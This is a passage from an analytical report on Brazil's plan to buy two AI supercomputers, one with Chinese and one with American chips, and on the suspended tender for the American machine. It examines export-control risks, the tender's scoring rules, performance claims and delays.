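Three reports give July 2027 as the date of different events in the Chinese project. Ayres reported that the cooperation agreement with the Chinese companies was due to start then. *Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American* (The Next Web, 2026) gives it as the date work begins, and Forum Macao, citing the newspaper Gazeta do Povo, gives it as the start of operations. Ayres's version is the most convincing because, in the same sentence, she gives an operating date for the American machine but only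 a starting date for the Chinese agreement. If she is right, the Rio computers might not run until 2028.

There is no sign that Brazil had signed a binding purchase contract by December 2026. The iFlytek protocol requires a further agreement between the participants for each project. It also makes Serpro, rather than RNP, the technical lead, and Huawei is not a signatory, so it cannot be the contract for the Rio computers. The government may have signed an unpublished framework agreement with both companies. Until it also settles the price, equipment and delivery dates, either side could probably withdraw at little cost.

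The government named Huawei and iFlytek as partners without announcing a tender for the Rio project. This may make technology transfer easier to negotiate, but Brazil has no competing offer to compare with the R$1.276 billion. That sum covers five years of joint work as well as hardware, so it can't easily be compared with the roughly R$1 billion for the American machine to determine which country's chips are cheaper.

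### Spanish chip design and the Brazilian cloud

RISC-V, the basis of the partnership with Spain, is an instruction set, which is a list of the basic commands that a processor can carry out. Anyone may design a processor around it without buying a licence, so no company can withdraw it from Brazil. Designers who want to use the instruction set of the British company Arm, by contrast, need Arm's permission.

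The open standard covers only an early step in developing a chip. A designer still has to turn the list of commands into circuits, usually with software from American companies, and then find a foreign factory to make the chip. An AI accelerator also needs fast memory and many multiplication circuits, which RISC-V does not supply. The partnership could give Brazilian engineers valuable experience, but it is unlikely to produce a replacement for Nvidia's or Huawei's chips in time for either machine.

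The "Brazilian cloud" would be a public-private partnership for storing and processing data. According to Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador*, the government wants it to reduce dependence on large foreign providers and help Brazilian companies grow. In the 2024 plan, by contrast, only public bodies and state companies were to manage the government cloud's data centres. A private partner could bring money and experience, but the government would have to decide how much control to give it. In August the project was still being structured, and its chips will almost certainly be foreign.

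### The reasons officials gave

The government said its strategy was "not to depend on a single company, technology or country", and linked the investments to national control over data. Vargas Garcia wanted foreign products that would give Brazil faster access to advanced technology without locking it into one supplier.

Neither statement mentions US export controls, tariffs or price, nor does The Brazilian Report's summary of Santos's account. Any link between these factors and Brazil's decision is an inference, and the case for each is different.

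Export controls are the most plausible explanation for Brazil's decision to buy from both countries. The short-lived US chip export caps of 2025 had covered Brazil, and Brazil's AI plan warns of "technological curtailment measures". The Next Web connects the decision to the frequent changes in US rules. But the decision came three months before BIS introduced its licence requirement for Brazil, so that requirement cannot have caused it. At most, officials anticipated a similar rule.

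Ayres mentions recent US tariffs on Brazilian goods as background. The tariffs raise the price of Brazilian exports in the United States and would affect GPU prices in Brazil only indirectly, if they weakened the real. They could still have made a Chinese partnership more attractive politically. Lula was running for re-election against Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator who promised closer ties with President Trump, and buying from both powers let Lula show independence from Washington without giving up American chips. At the announcement, he said Brazil wanted to tell the world that neither the Chinese nor the Americans were better than Brazilians.

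Officials had complained since 2025 that computing in Brazil was expensive, but they mainly blamed taxes. Nobody appears to have said that Huawei offered a better deal than Nvidia.

During Lula's state visit to China in May 2025, Brazil and China agreed to propose a joint AI laboratory and to work together on training large language models, according to Brasil de Fato (2025). Lula said during the visit that he wanted everything China could share. A project to train a Portuguese-language model with a Chinese company follows naturally from that agreement, whether or not US policy changed.

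### Whether two suppliers reduce dependence

Having two suppliers helps Brazil most if one of them fails. If the US government refused to license more chips, Brazil could keep using the Rio computers and perhaps expand them. If Huawei could not deliver, the American machine would be unaffected. Brazil would also have people who had worked with both technologies, so it could change suppliers faster later.

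Diogo Cortiz, a professor at the Catholic University of São Paulo, made a version of this argument at the September seminar. He expects Chinese computing infrastructure to be very good in five or ten years, and thinks Brazilians should start learning its software and operating systems now. If he is right, the experience Brazilians gain from the first machine could be more valuable than the machine itself.

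#### Separate software

The protection is weaker for work already under way. Programmers usually write AI models in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes the calculations to chip-specific software, such as Nvidia's CUDA or Huawei's CANN. A simple model may need few changes to move from one to the other, but a large training run often relies on routines tuned to one chip's memory and network. Engineers would have to rewrite and test these routines before the run could continue on the other company's chips.

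Huawei's software is also still developing. Neri reports that in September 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek extended its work with Huawei on open-source software for Ascend chips. Brazilian engineers could use and adapt any code the companies publish, but RNP may have to spend time on problems that Nvidia's customers no longer have.

A finished model is much easier to move because it is mainly a file of numbers. Engineers could train a Portuguese model in Rio and, after some conversion, run it on Nvidia chips in Rio Grande do Norte. The two machines can therefore back each other up better for running models than for training them. The "sovereign software stack" could make them better backups if Brazil builds one common layer for both machines. But Brazil will have two separate stacks if Huawei and the winner of the American tender each help to build one around their own chips.

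#### Split money and staff

The Next Web lists the inability to pool the machines as a drawback of buying from both countries. But the machines could hardly train one model together even with identical chips, because the two sites are about 2,000 kilometres apart. The larger drawback is that the money is divided. At the rough price of $60,000 per GB300 used for the other countries' plans, R$1 billion would buy about 3,200 chips if all of it went on hardware. The combined R$2.276 billion would buy about 7,300, enough to finish the same training run in less than half the time.

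That comparison is somewhat unfair to the government, since part of the Rio budget is for research and training. Two sites also let more groups work at once, and a breakdown at one does not stop the other. But Brazil will have to pay for two buildings, two networks and two teams of engineers, and its science ministry already considers the shortage of technology workers serious. Specialists in Ascend systems will be especially hard to hire because few institutions outside China use these systems.

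#### Chinese chip supply

Huawei's ability to deliver depends partly on US policy. US export controls cover high-speed memory for accelerators and the machines Chinese factories need to make advanced chips, so Chinese manufacturers cannot expand output as freely as the Taiwanese company TSMC. Chinese AI companies also want Huawei's Ascend chips, and the Chinese government might prefer that Huawei supply them first.

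Brazil's order would be small by Chinese standards. At $40,000 per chip, the rough price of an H200, the entire Rio budget would buy about 6,200 accelerators, fewer than the 10,000 that iFlytek uses to run its latest model. Ascends may cost less, so the budget could buy more of them, but Huawei could probably still fill the order. The greater risk is that Brazil would later have to wait behind Chinese customers for spare parts or additional chips.

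The government's claim is true of companies and countries in the narrow sense that neither Nvidia nor Washington could stop both projects just by withholding American chips. But US policy can still directly affect the machine that uses those chips, and it can affect the other through its effects on China's factories.

### How the US guidance on Huawei applies

As The Next Web noted, the Brazilian government has not said whether it thinks BIS's 2025 warning about Ascend chips applies to the Rio project.

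The warning does not name the Ascend 950, but may cover it as a comparable chip. Much would depend on whether the manufacturer broke US rules in making the chips and whether RNP knew. RNP could ask Huawei to show that its manufacturer had any licence it needed. If Huawei refused, it would be harder for RNP to claim later that it did not know.

RNP would not be the only party at risk:

| Who | Possible connection with the chips | Most serious practical risk |
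|---|---|---|
| RNP | buying or operating them | loss of American equipment and spare parts |
| Finep, the agency that manages the science fund | financing them | loss of access to American technology |
| Universities and companies | using them to train or run models | loss of access to American chips |
| Brazilian contractors | transporting, installing or servicing them | fines and loss of American suppliers |
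| American citizens and companies in the project | any of these | prosecution in the United States |

Nobody in Brazil appears to have received the chips yet, so these risks are still in the future. An American engineer at RNP would be much easier for US authorities to reach than a Brazilian student who submits a job to the computer, and BIS would probably look first at the organisations that buy and run the system. RNP's main work is running a national network, so losing American equipment could harm it more than losing the Rio computers.

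BIS put both Huawei and iFlytek on its Entity List in 2019. The listing does not by itself forbid buying from the two companies, but it restricts sending them American goods and technology. Brazilian engineers who worked on both machines would therefore need to be careful about what they shared. For example, giving iFlytek's staff controlled technical information about an American system could require a US licence, even if the conversation took place in Rio.

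Letting iFlytek train its models on the American machine would create another problem, because using about 200 GB300s would reach the November rule's limit on computing power for Chinese companies.

The American supplier now needs a licence to deliver to Brazil regardless of the Huawei project, but BIS could consider that project when it reviews the application. The Chinese purchase, meant to protect Brazil against losing American supplies, could therefore make them harder to obtain. Brazil can argue that LNCC, which wrote the terms for the American purchase, is a separate institution from RNP and that neither has anything to do with the other's chips. That argument is weakened by the fact that both projects come from the same ministry's plan and draw on the same fund.

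### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

It is unclear whether the United States or China has responded officially to the two-supplier plan, or whether Brazil consulted Washington before announcing it. BIS cited the risk of diversion when it added Brazil to its licensing list in November. The planned TikTok data centre fits that concern better than the Huawei deal does, because buying Huawei's chips does not divert American ones. The Huawei deal may still have counted against Brazil, but there is no evidence that it did.

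Chinese coverage was favourable. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported Cortiz's view that Brazil was right to buy from both countries. The blog 财经无忌 presented the Rio project as one of the first national projects to follow the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026 with 29 signatories. It also welcomed the prospect of Chinese companies competing directly with Nvidia in Brazil.

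## The suspended tender for Brazil's AI supercomputer

Brazil planned to buy the American half of its two-supplier package through Public Selection 27/2026, a tender estimated at R$959 million (about $185 million). FACC, a private foundation that makes purchases for LNCC, suspended the tender on 29 October 2026, six days before bids were due.

### What the winner would have to supply

FACC and LNCC signed the technical terms on 19 August, the day before Lula announced the purchase. The main conditions come from FACC's *Termo de Referência* (2026):

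| Item | Condition |
|---|---|
| Site | Augusto Severo science park in Macaíba, Rio Grande do Norte |
| Delivery | at most 520 days after the contract |
| Payment | three equal instalments of about R$319.7 million |
| Power | at most 3 megawatts for processors, storage and network |
| Storage | 20 petabytes of fast flash memory and 30 petabytes of slower storage |
| Warranty and support | at least five years |
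| Availability | 97% of the computing resources |

*Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the whole purchase is a single lot and that FACC bars consortia. LNCC would therefore have one company to hold responsible for everything. But that company would have to find a Brazilian partner for repairs, work with at least five research institutes and train 1,000 AI specialists in three years. Few companies could do all this alone, though a group of smaller firms might have managed it.

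The August terms set a lower training target than the one the government announced. The science minister, Luciana Santos, said the tender would train 5,000 Brazilians in five years, according to Vilela (2026), in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*. The terms call for 1,000 specialists, who would need only 40 hours of teaching each, and a 320-hour course for 40 engineers. They also require the supplier's senior researchers to provide 1,200 hours of mentoring a year.

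FACC would pay the first instalment when it signs the contract, the second on final acceptance of the machine and the third a year later. The foundation would therefore pay a third of the money before any equipment arrived, but the supplier would have to provide a guarantee for the full advance, according to Queiroz (2026) in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*.

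Lula said he chose Rio Grande do Norte to reduce regional inequality (Lusa's *Brazil* (2026)). The state also leads Brazil in wind power. The science park belongs to the state's federal university, but hosting the machine would not make the university its owner. According to Queiroz, the draft contract still had blanks where it should have named the agreements for using the building.

### Which precision the 7,200 petaflops refers to

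The government says the machine will reach 7,200 petaflops but has not said at what numerical precision. Vilela compares this figure with 27 petaflops for Santos Dumont, which makes the new computer look 267 times as fast. The comparison is misleading because Santos Dumont's usual figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, and reaching 7,200 petaflops at 64 bits would take about 107,000 H100s, costing billions of dollars.

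FACC's terms don't settle the question. They contain no petaflop figure and no minimum speed. The accelerators must support 16-bit arithmetic, while support for 4 and 64 bits is only desirable. The power limit is more helpful. The table applies the same rough figures as before, two kilowatts and $60,000 per GB300:

| Precision of the 7,200 petaflops | GB300s needed | Power, megawatts | Cost, $ million |
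|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 480 | 1.0 | 29 |
| 8 bits | 1,440 | 2.9 | 86 |
| 16 bits | 2,880 | 5.8 | 173 |

A 16-bit machine would need almost twice the available power and leave only about $12 million for storage, taxes, training and five years of support. A 4-bit machine would fit easily but use less than a sixth of the budget. The government therefore probably means 8 bits, or 16 bits with the sparsity shortcut that doubles the theoretical speed. I infer this from current hardware, and chips on sale in 2027 may do more work per watt.

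If the figure is for 8-bit precision, the new machine would be about nine times as fast as Santos Dumont, whose Nvidia GPUs reach roughly 776 petaflops at that precision. With 1,440 GB300s running at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, it could complete a training run the size of LatamGPT's in about a day. That would be a large improvement for Brazilian researchers, even if the comparison with 27 petaflops exaggerates it.

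### Whether it would be in the world's top ten

Luciana Santos said the computer would be among the ten most powerful on the planet. Lusa reports a narrower claim, that it would be in the top ten for AI processing capacity. Neither claim specifies a ranking.

The machine would probably be too slow to make the TOP500, which ranks computers by 64-bit speed. With 1,440 GB300s, its theoretical 64-bit speed would be only 1.9 petaflops. Bidders could offer chips that are better at 64-bit arithmetic, but they have little reason to under the terms, because none of the scored tests of AI speed requires it.

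Comparing the machines by AI speed is fairer, but the claim still looks doubtful. If the 4,480 Nvidia GPUs in Barcelona's MareNostrum 5 match standard H100s, they would reach about 8,900 petaflops at 8 bits. Brazil's machine would then be slower than MareNostrum 5, which Spain inaugurated in 2023.

Private AI companies own much larger systems. Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 H100 GPUs at one site in 2024, enough for nearly 200,000 petaflops at 8 bits. A 3-megawatt computer can't match that. The government's claim is more plausible if it counts only public research machines and means 7,200 petaflops at 16 bits, since MareNostrum 5 has about 4,400 at that precision. But other countries will also add machines before Brazil's is ready.

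### How FACC would compare the bids

Most of the technical score comes from MLPerf, a set of industry tests that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. In the original terms, speed in training models counted for 35% of the technical score and speed in running them for 25%. Fast delivery counted for 15%, energy efficiency and storage for 10% each, and mentoring for 5%.

In each test, the best bidder gets full marks and the others get marks in proportion. If one company trains a model in 10 hours and another takes 20, the second gets half the marks. Because there is no minimum speed, the size of the machine depends on competition. A company that bid alone would get full marks on every speed test however small its computer was.

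A bidder without a full-sized machine available may test a small part of one and extrapolate the result. The winner must repeat the tests on the installed computer before FACC accepts it, which should discourage exaggeration.

The original terms also contradict themselves. One passage replaces the weights above with a score based equally on the energy used to run models and the energy used to train them, so a small, efficient machine could outscore a much larger one. Another passage offers extra marks under criterion 8 to suppliers that share the designs of their older servers, but criterion 8 is delivery time.

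#### The new weight for national production

FACC later changed the final score in an erratum. Queiroz describes the old and new weights:

| | Technical quality | National production | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 70% | – | 30% |
| Revised rule | 70% | 20% | 10% |

In a hypothetical tender, bidder A offers the better and cheaper machine but makes nothing in Brazil, while bidder B offers a machine that is slightly worse and more expensive but qualifies fully as national production.

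| | Technical score | Price score | National production score | Total, original rule | Total, revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | 90 | 90 | 0 | **90** | 72 |
| Bidder B | 85 | 80 | 100 | 83.5 | **87.5** |

Under the original rule, A gets 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 90 = 90 points and wins. Under the revised rule, A gets 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 90 = 72 points, and B wins easily.

If two bidders offered the same price, the one without national production would now need a technical score almost 29 points higher to win. A low price could hardly make up the difference. The cheapest bid gets 100 price points and one twice as expensive gets 50, so halving the price gains a bidder only five points in the final score, compared with 15 before.

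The example assumes that national production earns either zero or 100 points, but the erratum lists the documents a bidder can use as proof without clearly explaining how FACC would turn them into a score, according to Queiroz. The formulas that gave price a 30% weight also remained in the original call. The erratum puts the combined weight of the first six technical criteria at 80%, although they add up to 75%.

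### Why national production does not give control of the chips

To earn the new points, a bidder must show that its servers meet the Basic Production Process (PPB), Brazil's list of manufacturing steps that a company must carry out in the country. For servers, these steps are mainly assembly and testing. The accelerators can still be imported as finished parts.

The rule could bring Brazil factory work, tax revenue and people who can repair the servers, but it would not give the country the chip's design, access to the factory that makes it or the right to buy more. Queiroz also notes that foreign manufacturers could still develop and control the main accelerators in a machine that earns the points.

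Assembling the servers in Brazil does not free the chips from US export rules either. The ministry's own alternative is to work on open RISC-V chips, an effort the Eldorado Institute in Campinas will lead. The ministry expects this to take 10 to 15 years, according to Vilela.

### Possible bidders

According to an Argentine report, El Destape's *Brasil lanza una licitación millonaria para construir una de las diez supercomputadoras* (2026), the government expected Nvidia chips, and Brazilian media reported that only Nvidia had the technology to meet the terms. The report does not attribute the claim about Nvidia's technology to any official.

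The terms favour Nvidia without requiring its chips. The list of software the supplier must install names at least ten Nvidia products, including its CUDA tools and programs for running language models. A bidder may replace any of them with an equivalent, but must prove that the replacement does the same job, works with the rest of the software and performs at least as well. FACC can disqualify a bidder that fails to do so.

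AMD has declared its interest in the tender. In an O Globo interview carried by GDA's *Amd quer fornecer chips para supercomputador do brasil* (2026), Sergio Santos, who runs AMD in Brazil, said the company would take part through partners. These include HP, Lenovo and Dell, which design complete systems and could bid in their own names. Santos also said AMD had given the science ministry information while the ministry was preparing the tender.

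AMD has about 5% of the world market for AI accelerators, compared with 80% to 90% for Nvidia, according to GDA. AMD also hopes to sell ordinary processors, since AI agents that browse the web and run programs need more of them. Sergio Santos called AMD the only company that supplies both kinds of chip, but Nvidia supplied both for the upgraded Santos Dumont. The companies that build the systems would choose between AMD and Nvidia, and more than one company might offer each brand.

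#### Chinese suppliers

The August terms let Chinese companies compete. They accept "GPUs, NPUs, etc.", and NPU (neural processing unit) is Huawei's term for its Ascend accelerators. They also do not ban Chinese companies or companies that the United States has blacklisted. Lenovo, one of AMD's partners, is Chinese, so a Chinese company could also supply a machine with American chips.

A bid with Huawei's Ascend chips would still have to match a long list of software written for Nvidia's GPUs and deliver enough speed within a 3-megawatt power limit. That limit could matter more to Huawei than to Nvidia or AMD, because Chinese factories lack some of the equipment for making the most efficient chips. A Huawei win would also leave Brazil with two Chinese systems, when the government wanted one from each country. The terms don't let FACC reject a bid for that reason, though FACC could change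 this when it revises them.

### If Washington blocks delivery or support

The August terms do not cover the possibility that a foreign government stops the supplier from delivering or maintaining the machine. The supplier must obtain the manufacturer's declaration that spare parts will be available throughout the warranty, but the manufacturer cannot promise that the US government will allow them to be supplied. FACC left the detailed penalties to the call and the contract, which could still contain a general clause on events outside the supplier's control.

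The gap became more important on 19 November, when the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to Brazil. FACC had suspended the tender three weeks earlier, so it can still fix the gap before signing a contract. It could, for example, withhold the first instalment until the supplier has a licence, or specify who bears the cost if the United States refuses one. Otherwise a court might have to decide whether the supplier had broken the contract and whether FACC could reclaim its advance.

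Waiting for a licence would also use up delivery time. The original terms allow 520 days for delivery but give no delivery points to a bidder that needs more than 360. A bidder that added several months for a US licence could therefore score up to 15 technical points less than one that assumed quick approval.

Several other conditions would help LNCC keep the machine running if a supplier withdrew. LNCC would have permanent licences for the essential software, including the firmware that controls the servers. The supplier could not install updates remotely or send data about users' work to outside servers without permission. LNCC could also move any model to another company's hardware, since the supplier must demonstrate that models work outside its own system. FACC would disqualify a bidder that could not demonstrate this.

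These conditions give Brazil control over how the computer operates, but they don't guarantee a supply of replacement GPUs. If the United States blocked spare parts in the third year, LNCC could keep using the machine, but its capacity would slowly shrink. Another American supplier would need the same permission, and Chinese accelerators would not fit into the existing servers without a major redesign.

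### Temporary computing power abroad

The supplier would have to provide temporary capacity, equal to at least 5% of the accelerators and storage in the bid, so that Brazilian teams could start developing language models before the machine is ready. For a machine with 1,440 GB300s, the minimum would be 72 chips, or one of Nvidia's large racks.

The original deadline was 90 days after signing. According to Queiroz, the erratum extended it to 180 days and allowed the supplier to provide the capacity remotely, from a cloud service, its own premises or a partner's. Queiroz found no unambiguous requirement that the equipment be in Brazil.

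Brazil's first work on a sovereign AI machine could therefore take place in an American data centre. The practical advantage is that a supplier could offer chips already running in the United States without shipping them to Brazil. But FACC's ban on sending data outside the buyer's systems would be hard to apply to a computer that is itself outside them. Teams could reduce the risk by using only public data during this period, and FACC could remove it by requiring a Brazilian site.

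### Delays and present status

FACC planned to open the bids on 8 October 2026, between the two rounds of the presidential election, but then moved the date to 4 November, after the run-off. Queiroz found no evidence in the documents of an electoral motive, and the many changes in the erratum are reason enough to give bidders more time.

The election still mattered to bidders, because the winning bidder would depend on public money for years. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (2026) warned on 6 October that the next president could undo the project. Flávio Bolsonaro's programme left his plans for it unclear. Lula's re-election on 25 October removed the immediate risk of a hostile new government, but the winning bidder would still depend on the budget. Under FACC's terms, payments stop if the public funder ends the project for any reason.

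Four days after the election, FACC cancelled the November session so it could combine the technical specifications into one consistent version. It must also decide how large a guarantee the supplier must provide against failing to carry out the contract. The revised terms require at least 10% of the price, while the draft contract requires 5%, a difference of about R$48 million, according to Queiroz. FACC would make its last payment one year into the five-year warranty, so the guarantee would be one of its few ways to put pressure on the supplier during the remaining four years.

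Once FACC republishes the call, companies will have another 35 working days to prepare their bids. As of 3 November, FACC had set no date for republishing it, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. If it republished the call in the first week of December, the bids would open in late January 2027.

The government had hoped to start operating the machine in late 2027. If FACC signed a contract in March 2027, the supplier would have until August 2028 to deliver, with more time after that for installation and testing. Queiroz thinks delivery could slip to 2029 if FACC signs late enough.

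A long delay could also affect the funding. The agreement providing R$960 million for the purchase runs until August 2030. Unless the public funder, Finep, extends it, FACC would have to accept the machine by August 2029 to make the last payment before the agreement ends.
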